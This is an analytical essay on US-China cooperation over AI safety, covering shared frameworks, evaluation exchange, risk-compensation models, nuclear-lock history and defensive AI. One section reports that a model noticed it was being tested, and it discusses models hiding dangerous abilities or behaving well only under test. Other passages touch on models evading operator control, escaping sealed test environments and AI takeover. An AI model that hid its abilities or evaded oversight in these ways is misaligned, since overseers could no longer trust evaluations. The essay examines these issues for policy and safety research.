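The Singapore Consensus is the closest thing to a shared American and Chinese text. It came out of a meeting organised by Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Steering committee members from Chinese institutions included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Those from American institutions included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The contributors, who all took part as individuals, also included employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group, and of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

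The list of contributors includes two people from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, but nobody from the US government. It also includes nobody from DeepSeek or Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), two of the Chinese developers whose models most worry American officials.

Casper and Mindermann write that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", which is close to calling such cooperation zero-regret. They compare it to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. The comparison slightly understates the risk of sharing AI safety research, because a rival could use some of it in an attack, unlike Boeing's safety data.

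The Consensus is a research agenda, so it contains no commitments for companies or governments. The other texts differ in how binding they are and in who decides how much risk is acceptable.

| Text | Force | Who decides how much risk is too much |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | None | Nobody yet |
| International technical standards | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts them | Usually whoever applies the standard |
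| US AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Each organisation |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | No fixed line |
| China's registration and testing rules | Binding in China | Regulators |
| Company safety frameworks | The company's own promise | The company |

NIST, the US standards agency, published the American framework in 2023 and added a companion on generative AI a year later. It sets out how organisations can look for risks and assign responsibility for them. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, called it the most robust American approach to AI governance at the time, but thought it was of limited help in dealing with the risks it helps to identify.

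China's Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, is a similar kind of document. It sorts risks by type and matches them with countermeasures. The risks include loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons.

China also has rules that companies must obey, although Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that the country still has no single national law on AI. 周's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that at a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, from development to use. Regulators would review the rules periodically, because the technology changes quickly, and would let companies try out products under supervision. The agency would also push companies to disclose risks promptly and to report incidents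 and vulnerabilities.

Company frameworks go furthest on thresholds, because they usually specify which abilities would trigger extra protection. Bucknall and colleagues report that several leading Western developers had published such frameworks by 2025, and that 13 more companies had agreed to do so under commitments made at a summit in Seoul. In China, a first group of 17 companies joined voluntary safety commitments organized by CAICT.

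These texts agree mostly on process, the area that commits states to least. They all advise looking for risks before release, monitoring afterwards, and learning from incidents. Wang's plan for incident reporting would fit easily into the Consensus, which calls for shared reporting across almost every kind of risk. Both also raise some of the same concerns about ordinary users, such as deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots. None of the texts sets a common threshold for biological or cyber risk, or a common set of safeguards for the two governments to require.

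### The November plan and "AI safety in parallel"

American aims for the talks shifted during 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May, Treasury Secretary Bessent was planning a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. By November, he expected the official dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to his remarks in The Straits Times. He did not propose a common threshold or mandatory tests.

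Beijing has publicly asked for broader cooperation. 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang called on countries to develop safety governance standards together and to coordinate vulnerability notices and risk warnings within a multilateral framework. The two proposals are compatible, but a bilateral exchange of methods is much easier both to arrange and to abandon than a multilateral standard.

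Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning for this kind of exchange in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share selected lessons. The most important decisions happen inside each country. Officials would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and the rest would take place in unofficial "track two" meetings.

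Sheehan thinks tests for dangerous new abilities, such as finding novel pathogens or deliberately evading an operator's control, would be among the most valuable things to share. He accepts that learning how to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it. He favours sharing techniques that add far more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. If technical exchange proves too risky, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

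Each country could learn from the other. American researchers have worked on frontier AI safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have spent four years registering and testing models and writing standards with companies and academics. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how the Chinese system works, though he does not want the United States to copy its rules, many of which began as a way to control information online.

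Sheehan also wants the talks to give each side a better idea of what the other is doing. A government that hears nothing about its rival's precautions will tend to assume there are none and race harder. American officials cannot take a Chinese assurance on trust, but a few hours of detailed questions can show whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Sheehan distinguishes this confidence in the other side's understanding from confidence in its intentions. He would not loosen chip controls in exchange for safety work, because he doubts that a state would do the work well if it did it only as a concession.

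This design does well on the zero-regret test because no state has to take a precaution it wouldn't have taken anyway. For the same reason, the precautions themselves don't count as gains from cooperation. The exchange adds lessons and a better view of the rival, which could still justify a few meetings. But it doesn't bring about precautions that a country would take only if its rival took them too, such as the 60-day delay, and Sheehan concedes that his approach may prove insufficient.

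Other analysts have made similar proposals. At a Brookings Institution event in October, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thought the two governments saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he suggested standards, principles and guidelines as a more realistic subject.

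### Four areas of technical work

Some kinds of exchange are riskier than others. The table shows how Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of technical safety work against the four risks they see in cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
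| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms confirm facts that the operator already knows, such as how much computing it used, so research on them should not make models more powerful. Some mathematical methods could reveal properties of a model that its developers had missed, but the two sides can leave those out. The higher ratings come mainly from equipment, because engineers may need detailed knowledge of a rival's chips to design a device that checks them, and a dishonest partner could build a flaw into the device.

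Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they record what everyone involved already knows, and nobody has to hand over models, secrets or computers. The main danger is that governments can shape a protocol to suit their own interests, which may lower its scientific quality.

Bucknall and colleagues use "infrastructure" to mean the equipment and software that researchers share, from test programs to a joint computing cluster. It can be used for almost any project, including harmful ones, and connecting it to existing national systems may expose how those systems work. But partners on a shared system are also more likely to notice what the others are doing with it. Some infrastructure is fairly harmless. For example, safety institutes from several countries have run a joint trial using two test platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, without having to share sensitive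 systems.

Evaluations rank as riskier than protocols. A good test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon requires knowledge of chemical weapons, and it gives anyone trying to build such a model a way to measure progress. Joint testing may also require one side to give the other special access to its models.

These ratings explain why the paper favours verification research and protocols, but they are rough. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and a group in Beijing might well fill in the table differently. Research on chip-level checks, for example, could look more threatening to a country that is trying to hide how far its chip industry has progressed. The low ratings for protocols also come with a drawback, because neither side learns much from a text that contains only what both already know. The benefit has to come from using the same method and being able to read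 each other's results.

Bessent's "best practices" for testing could mean protocols or evaluations, which a government would want to treat separately. A document on how to design and report an uplift study is a protocol, while evaluations include the test questions and the techniques for getting the best performance from a model. American and Chinese officials could exchange the protocol at little risk without sharing the evaluations.

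### What a test gives away

Even the document gives a rival some information. A list of dangers shows what a government fears, and a new item suggests that something has recently alarmed it. Test questions show what its experts know, and scores show what its models can do. If a country's score on a hacking test jumps from 20% to 70% in a year, its rival learns a good deal about its progress.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials argue safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Some people count this as a reason to talk. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. Both governments can gain if what they learn reassures them, but the side with more to hide will usually lose more.

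The two sides can limit the loss by starting with dangers that are already public knowledge and reporting only whether a model crossed the threshold. In the uplift example, the rival would learn only whether the result was above 15 points. A bare result is less useful for improving the test, because a "no" could mean that the model is safe or that the testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities. Casper and Mindermann describe a more ambitious solution in which outside testers never see a model's weights and the developer never sees the questions. They think secure outside testing is technically possible, but much of the engineering remains to be done.

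### Whose industry a standard helps

Companies and governments have long used technical standards to gain an advantage, and China has become active in writing them. Its market regulator says the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular industries, including smart cities and manufacturing, where Chinese companies have a lot of experience. China has also worked with several countries on a guideline for risks from generative AI, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models.

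Bucknall and colleagues think this kind of influence can do harm. Because the World Trade Organization favors international standards, China can hold foreign companies to standards that Chinese companies pushed through a United Nations telecommunications body. But the researchers regard such misuse as the exception and note that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

The risk that a standard favours one side's companies depends on what it covers. A rule about how smart-city equipment connects can favour whichever company already builds it that way, while a form for reporting test results favours hardly anyone. Safety thresholds are the more serious case in AI, because the leading Chinese models are downloadable and the leading American ones are closed. Casper and Mindermann want developers to test the effects of deliberate retraining on downloadable models before releasing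 them, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. These are good safety reasons, but a strict requirement would fall mostly on Chinese companies. Beijing could just as easily propose compulsory registration, which would favour Chinese companies because they already know how to handle it.

Neither side needs to avoid the subject for this reason. A government can ask its own companies what a draft standard would cost them before it agrees, and if the test method is voluntary, it can still refuse any threshold that others later attach to it.

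### Models that notice the test

A test is also less informative if the model can detect it, because the model might then hide a dangerous ability or behave well only during the test. When the evaluation company Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be under test. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. Casper and Mindermann cite this as one of several cases in which such awareness has undermined a test.

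A common standard could make it easier for models to tell when they are being tested. If both countries publish the same test format and use it for years, descriptions of it will appear in later models' training data, and those models may learn to recognise it. Keeping the questions secret helps only partly, because a model can recognise the format alone. Testers would need to vary the setting, remove obvious signs of a test, and compare how the model behaves with and without those signs.

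The same problem is also a good subject for exchange. Developers in both countries face it, and a better way to measure whether a model has noticed a test does little to make the model more powerful. China Daily reports that Sheehan named it at the Brookings event as a topic for technical talks, along with how to build sealed test environments that can contain a model. The two sides would be wiser to share how they measure the problem than to share every method they use to disguise tests, since a dishonest developer could train its model to recognize those methods.

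### Standards that nobody checks

Each side would run these tests on its own models, so each could report whatever results it liked. Developers have trouble keeping to their own limits even without a rival to deceive. Casper and Mindermann note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after a model crossed an earlier threshold. A government under military pressure would have at least as much reason to revise its own.

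A rival's false report harms a state only if that state acts on it. A shared vocabulary or test method is still useful at home when the rival lies, and the lie does little harm as long as officials treat the rival's reports as claims to investigate. Required safeguards are riskier, because a state that delays its own models on the strength of a false report loses time. Governments would therefore need a way to check compliance before making safeguards a mutual obligation, or else limit themselves to safeguards they would want anyway.

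Anyone can already check test results for Kimi or DeepSeek by downloading the model and running the agreed test, and American and British testers have examined both. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, which they can at most query remotely, where the companies allow it. Neither country can test the models that the other's laboratories keep for internal use. If the two governments simply exchanged test reports, Washington could often check the results it received, but Beijing mostly could not. Beijing could reasonably ask for supervised access to American models before it agreed to anything more than an exchange of methods.

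## Giving a rival safety technology, and whether it can raise the risk

A shared test helps a rival find the dangers in its own AI systems, and safety technology would help it remove them. Sharing that technology seems an easy choice, because a serious accident could harm other countries too. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s and decided that it would be safer if the Soviet Union had better control of its own nuclear weapons.

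### The locks on nuclear weapons

The technology was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until its operator enters a secret code, which they receive only in a crisis. Without locks, a government has to rely on its officers to follow orders. Because communications might fail, President Eisenhower had authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons on their own if Soviet troops invaded. He knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command" (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, 2022).

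In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. A lock also adds nothing to a weapon's range or explosive power, so the idea could not help Soviet engineers build a better bomb.

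Chinese weapons scientists asked for similar help in the 1990s, and Washington refused. By then American engineers were building the locks deep into the warhead's electronics, and Washington appears to have feared that explaining a modern lock would reveal how part of the weapon worked. Knowledge would also have passed mostly from the United States to China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, power and security, "eager to learn" from an American side that led in all three.

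RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies this case to AI. It argues that experts who already know each other make later cooperation possible, but that help with safety must not also advance the rival's capabilities. It therefore suggests that Washington may do better to avoid technical help and stick to risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

The early locks met that condition unusually well, but even they could have changed how governments behaved. A government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire or station them closer to a border. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit this cancelled, because nobody can count the unauthorised launches the locks prevented.

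### When a safer technology leads to more accidents

This is risk compensation, and simple arithmetic shows how it can outweigh the original improvement. In the following invented example, a developer chooses a speed v between 0 and 1. Speed brings it benefits worth 10v. The chance of a disaster, which would cost it 100, is hv², where h measures how hazardous the technology is. So the developer maximises

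$$10v - 100hv^2$$

The best speed is 1/(20h), or 1 if that formula gives a higher number.

| Hazard h | Speed chosen | Chance of disaster | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 8 |

Halving the hazard doubles the chance of disaster, because the developer goes twice as fast and the danger grows with the square of speed. The developer is still better off, because the benefit of the extra speed outweighs the extra danger to it. A rival that would suffer from the disaster but gets none of the benefits is worse off. If the rival would also lose 100 in a disaster, giving away the technology that halved h raises its expected loss from 2.5 to 5.

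The developer reaches top speed at a hazard of 0.05, and any further improvement lowers the risk. But the hazard has to fall below 0.025 before the risk is lower than it was at the start, so the gift has to make the technology more than four times safer.

The result is different if something else was already limiting the developer's speed. If a shortage of chips keeps its speed at 0.5, halving the hazard halves the risk, from 2.5% to 1.25%. Sharing safety technology helps most when the rival's speed depends on its supply of chips, electricity or engineers, or when the rival is already going as fast as it can. It can backfire when the rival is holding back for fear of an accident.

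The size of the effect depends on how much the developer gains from speed. If each increase in speed is worth less than the last, with a benefit of 10v − 5v² at speed v, lowering the hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the risk only from 1.1% to 1.25%.

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in a model of a race between two states. Each state learns more about a technology over time, moving through three levels of knowledge at random. In every period it decides whether to use the technology and which version to use. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster, though a state that reaches the third level can no longer cause one. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives each state −1. Here e, which is always below 1, measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing.

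In one example, one state is a level ahead and e is 0.3. If using the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, both states wait, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version straight away. A second example sets e at 0.6 and leaves everything else the same. Working through the model with these values gives the chance that the whole race ends in disaster:

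| Enmity | Most powerful version 22% risky | Most powerful version 16% risky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 17% |

The moderate rivals stop being careful once the technology improves, so their risk roughly quadruples. The bitter rivals were never careful, so the improvement simply makes each attempt safer. This is the reverse of what most governments would probably assume, since it means that safety help is less likely to backfire between states that dread losing to each other. Enmity is still harmful in itself, because in this model more of it never lowers the risk. (Some versions of the race have several possible outcomes, and the table gives the safest, so real states could do worse.)

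The paper's practical example is autonomous weapons. Major armies had refrained from fielding fully autonomous ones for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial safety improvements might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes hold back safety results until they can greatly reduce the danger, or work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead.

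A newer model by *Fudenberg and Koh* (2026) gives some support. In it, two firms decide how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

Experiments with people suggest that other motives matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. As the title indicates, falling behind drove the unsafe choices. If people care more about their position in a race than about how large the danger is, a safer technology will tempt them into unsafe development less than the models predict. But each participant risked only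 their own setback, while the danger that matters between states is shared.

### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Some help makes a developer both safer and more capable, which is closer to giving it extra resources than to giving it a lock. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing gets cheaper. In their model each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises its chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. If X_s is the computing spent on safety and X_p the computing spent on performance, then

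$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more computing. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves, so a high θ means a large "safety tax".

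If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, extra computing makes the system safer only if θ is below 1. If the chance of disaster starts at 10%, doubling the developer's computing lowers it to 8.5% when θ is 0.5 and raises it to 11.7% when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold, θ = α/β, when identical developers also adjust their spending in response to each other. Cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely when θ is above that threshold.

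In the same model, a large enough subsidy to only one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to the somewhat more careful of two developers, because the other may cut corners to keep up. These results come from solving the model at many test values rather than from a proof. Developers in the model cannot drop out of the race, and it does not cover gifts of safety technology as such. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of sharing methods that improve both safety and performance, since these work much like cheaper computing.

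### What an exchange reveals about the race

Safety help also reveals each side's progress to the other. An engineer who explains how to control a certain kind of model has probably built one. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show that knowing a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous.

In their model, each state has a fixed research capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. Its performance in the race is the capability that remains. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety it chose. A race is "decisive" if a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory, and less decisive if the trailing state can still win by luck.

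Suppose both states can see each other's capability and the slightest lead wins. The leader then chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts 90%. Seeing each other's capability is therefore dangerous when the race is close, but it lets both sides take fewer risks when one is far ahead.

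When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mostly from weak states that fear they are behind and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy in highly decisive races between bitter rivals, but less dangerous in less decisive races. They expect races to become more decisive as the goal gets closer. Early in the work on the atomic bomb, for example, scientists in several countries published their results on fission, but they became secretive once success looked likely.

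The historical cases fit the model only partly. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 Washington knew that it had 40 missiles to Moscow's four. If discovering a wide gap calms a race, American production should have slowed, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 fits better. It showed that the race was close, and Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, sped up the American programme.

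If the United States and China exchanged methods for models already on the market, they would reveal little about their relative capabilities, because anyone can compare those models. Methods developed for unreleased models are more sensitive. If the two countries learned from them that they were closer in capability than either had thought, both might cut back on safety. To reduce this risk, they could share a method without saying which model it was for or how well it worked on that model.

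Secrecy is a disadvantage if the two governments later want to slow down together, since Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This doesn't contradict the result from Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model leaves out agreements to slow down. A state that expects to race to the end has more reason to hide its capabilities than one that hopes for a deal.

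### Safety methods that also make models more useful

Safety work can spill over into capabilities by raising a model's scores, as training on human ratings did. Bucknall and colleagues add that it can make a system reliable enough for uses that had been ruled out. For an army, this could matter more than a higher test score, because a model that follows orders consistently is both safer and easier to use in a drone than one that does not.

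Some recent examples involve more spillover than others:

- **Automated safety research.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan emphasises using future AI to improve human oversight, or even to replace the need for it. OpenAI had earlier planned to build an AI that could do alignment research as well as a person. Such a system could probably do much other AI research too, so sharing it would give away a large part of what the two countries are racing for.
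- **Sealed test environments.** Developers also train AI agents in simulated environments, so a better design for the sealed ones on Sheehan's list of topics could help them build more capable agents. Advice on how to stop a model getting out of a sealed environment carries less of this risk.
- **Repeatable calculations.** Besides reducing false alarms in verification, these help engineers trace faults in ordinary training. But DeepSeek's programs for them are already public, so an exchange would add little.

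Researchers have suggested several ways to decide what to share. Sheehan suggests comparing the gains in safety and capability. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, his example of 25% more safety for 2% more capability makes the system safer unless θ is above about 11, which would be a very large safety tax. But this comparison leaves out how the developer responds. In the invented example, a 25% improvement in safety lowers h from 0.1 to 0.08. The developer then speeds up from 0.5 to 0.625, and the chance of disaster rises from 2.5% to 3.1%, even with no spillover.

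Bucknall and colleagues distinguish methods by who gains from them. A method that advances AI everywhere may be a bad idea even for a country working alone, whereas one that fills a particular gap in the rival's knowledge mainly harms the leading country. It also matters what the rival already has, because a government can withhold only what its scientists have not yet published. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China became the largest foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers.

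### The price of withholding

Refusing to share safety technology is also risky, because some accidents cross borders. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic probably came from a research laboratory. Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Presumably it would threaten that country's rivals as well. They add that AI would give one state such a military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when control is most likely to fail.

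In the invented example, suppose the rival is already at top speed with a hazard of 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 10%. A technology that halves the hazard would reduce that chance to 5%. If a state withheld the technology for fear that the rival would speed up, it would leave the chance of disaster five percentage points higher than necessary, since the rival can't go any faster.

Whether sharing safety technology raises the risk depends on what is holding the rival back. American export controls limit China's supply of chips, and competition pushes companies in both countries to move quickly, so fear of accidents is probably not the main limit on how fast either country trains new models, which favours sharing. But armies keep people in control of weapons partly because they distrust AI. Making military AI somewhat more reliable could lead them to relax that control well before the systems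 are reliable enough to justify it.

Safeguards also address only some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could lead to catastrophe: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a build-up of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Better control methods address takeover, and locks could keep out some people who would misuse AI. Neither would do much to stop a state from attacking a rival that it fears is about to win. More reliable AI might even speed up the gradual transfer of power, since people would have less reason to make decisions themselves.

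### Safety knowledge that passes the regret test

Warnings come closest to passing. A safeguard makes a technology less dangerous, which may encourage its owner to go faster, whereas the owner learns from a warning that the technology is more dangerous than it seemed. Suppose the developer in the example believes that h is 0.05 when it is really 0.1. It goes at top speed and runs a 10% risk. Once it learns the true value, it slows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 2.5%. The rival may suspect a trick to slow it down, so the warning should include enough evidence for its own engineers to check. A warning can still do harm if it reveals a new way to attack or shows what an unreleased model can do.

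A state has little to regret in giving a rival basic security advice. The advice can help a laboratory stop thieves from copying a model or unauthorised staff from running it, without making the model more capable. Like the early nuclear locks, it works best when engineers can explain it without exposing the system it protects. The drawback for the state giving it is that its own spies will find the rival's models harder to reach.

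A state should decide case by case whether to share alignment and reliability methods. Explaining a published method gives away little. Before sharing an unpublished one, the state needs good reason to think either that something other than the lack of this method limits the rival's speed, or that the method reduces the danger by enough to outweigh any increase in speed. Methods that make weapons more dependable do not meet this standard, because they strengthen the rival's forces even if the rival uses them carefully.

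A leader could also ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard stays out of one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain over nuclear energy. Jensen and colleagues, summarising this work, note that the leader has a reason to offer such a pact only if it is far enough ahead in capability. Public American and Chinese models are only months apart, so the gap may already be too small. The pact would also bring back the problem of verification, because the leader would need to know that the laggard was staying out of the technology.

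## Defensive applications of AI that rivals could pursue together

Besides verification protocols and safety standards, Drexler wanted rivals to work together on defensive applications of AI. These are uses that protect a state and add little to its power to attack. Unlike the nuclear locks, which guarded against a rival's mistakes, they would guard against deliberate attacks by criminals or by the rival itself, so a state has to consider whether its partner could use the joint work against it.

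### When other states can tell defence from attack

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the severity of a security dilemma depends on two questions. Can other states tell defensive weapons from offensive ones? And is it easier to attack or to defend? The answers produce four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence looks like attack** | The most dangerous case. States that only want to be safe have to arm like aggressors. | Arming still alarms the rival, but both sides can be fairly secure. |
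| **Defence looks different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and they get some warning of aggression, but an attack may succeed. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. |

Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case, because its leaders expected whoever attacked to win quickly. He thought most of history fits the top right cell, where defending is easier than attacking but the same armies can do both.

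Money gives a rough measure of the advantage. Suppose a rival spends an extra $100 million on arms, and a state must spend c times as much to feel as safe as before. If the rival cannot tell that the state's new arms are defensive, it responds by spending c times the state's increase. When c is 0.5, the successive increases are $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, and their total never exceeds $200 million. When c is 1.5, they are $100 million, $150 million, $225 million and so on, growing without limit. But if the rival can see that the state bought only defences, it has no reason to respond, and the race stops whatever the value of c.

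Few weapons are purely defensive. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister expected even forts on the French border to give his country a freer hand in Central Europe. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles made its 1973 attack on Israel possible. AI models are even harder to classify because their owner can change what they do by giving them a new instruction.

### Drexler's verified defence on a vast scale

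Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could move the great powers from Jervis's most dangerous case to his safest. States would mass-produce defensive weapons with strictly limited capabilities, and inspectors would have to confirm those limits without learning too much.

The defence Drexler proposes depends as much on a verified limit on attacking weapons as on the number of defensive ones. In a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on a similar scale. If it takes five interceptors to stop one attacking drone, attack has the advantage at equal numbers, but a state with 10,000 interceptors could still stop 1,000 drones. It could not stop 5,000, and a rival with equally productive factories could build that many.

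Drexler predicted that such defences would be the last capabilities to arrive. He expected secure software first because AI was already improving quickly at programming and proving theorems in 2025. He expected manufacturing later because factories are harder to develop than software or sensors.

His claim about defence also depends on several assumptions:

- People can direct very powerful AI reliably.
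- Manufacturing grows enormously. Drexler himself lists robotics and autonomous weapons among the fields with unexpected delays.
- Inspectors can confirm that a weapon's limits are real and that its owner can't remove them later.
- Neither side gets far enough ahead during the build-up to attack from behind its own defences.

Drexler sees an advantage in the overlap between offensive and defensive production, since arms companies could switch to defence without wasting their investment. But the same overlap means that a state that leaves the agreement could turn its large, modern factories back to offensive weapons, and its rival might have only months to respond.

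### Why missile defence can look like preparation for attack

Missile defence shows why the build-up could be dangerous even if every weapon is defensive. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one builds interceptors that can stop 100. The interceptors are almost useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles would still get through. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's missiles, the rival has only 100 left for retaliation, and the interceptors could stop them all. The rival therefore has good reason to see the interceptors as preparation for a first strike.

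Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to retaliate, so one side can threaten the other by protecting its own cities. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason. Jervis contrasted such defences with stronger missile silos and better warning systems, which help a state survive an attack without making it easier to start one.

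Some defensive uses of AI would also threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent. A system that finds submarines could protect a coast from attack, but it would also threaten the missiles that the rival keeps at sea for retaliation. Using AI to secure a hospital's computers does not affect the nuclear balance, so two states could reasonably cooperate on that while refusing to discuss submarine detection.

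### Finding and fixing software flaws

A software flaw goes through four stages: someone discovers it, they report it privately to the program's maintainers, the maintainers publish a patch, and users install it. Anyone who learns of the flaw can attack computers that still have it. Installing the patch becomes more urgent once it is published, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. If half of the remaining users install the patch each month, about 6% of computers will still be exposed after four months.

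So far AI has sped up finding software flaws far more than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in an academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to search critical software. The company also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a running count. The totals below, for 2 November, come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

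| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Reviewers had checked about 20 possible flaws a day since late August. At that rate, they would need more than four years to check the 31,590 still waiting, and the model was adding new ones about ten times as fast as they worked. Repair was even slower, as the record gained 15 fixes and nearly 12,000 possible flaws in the eight weeks to 2 November, according to a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

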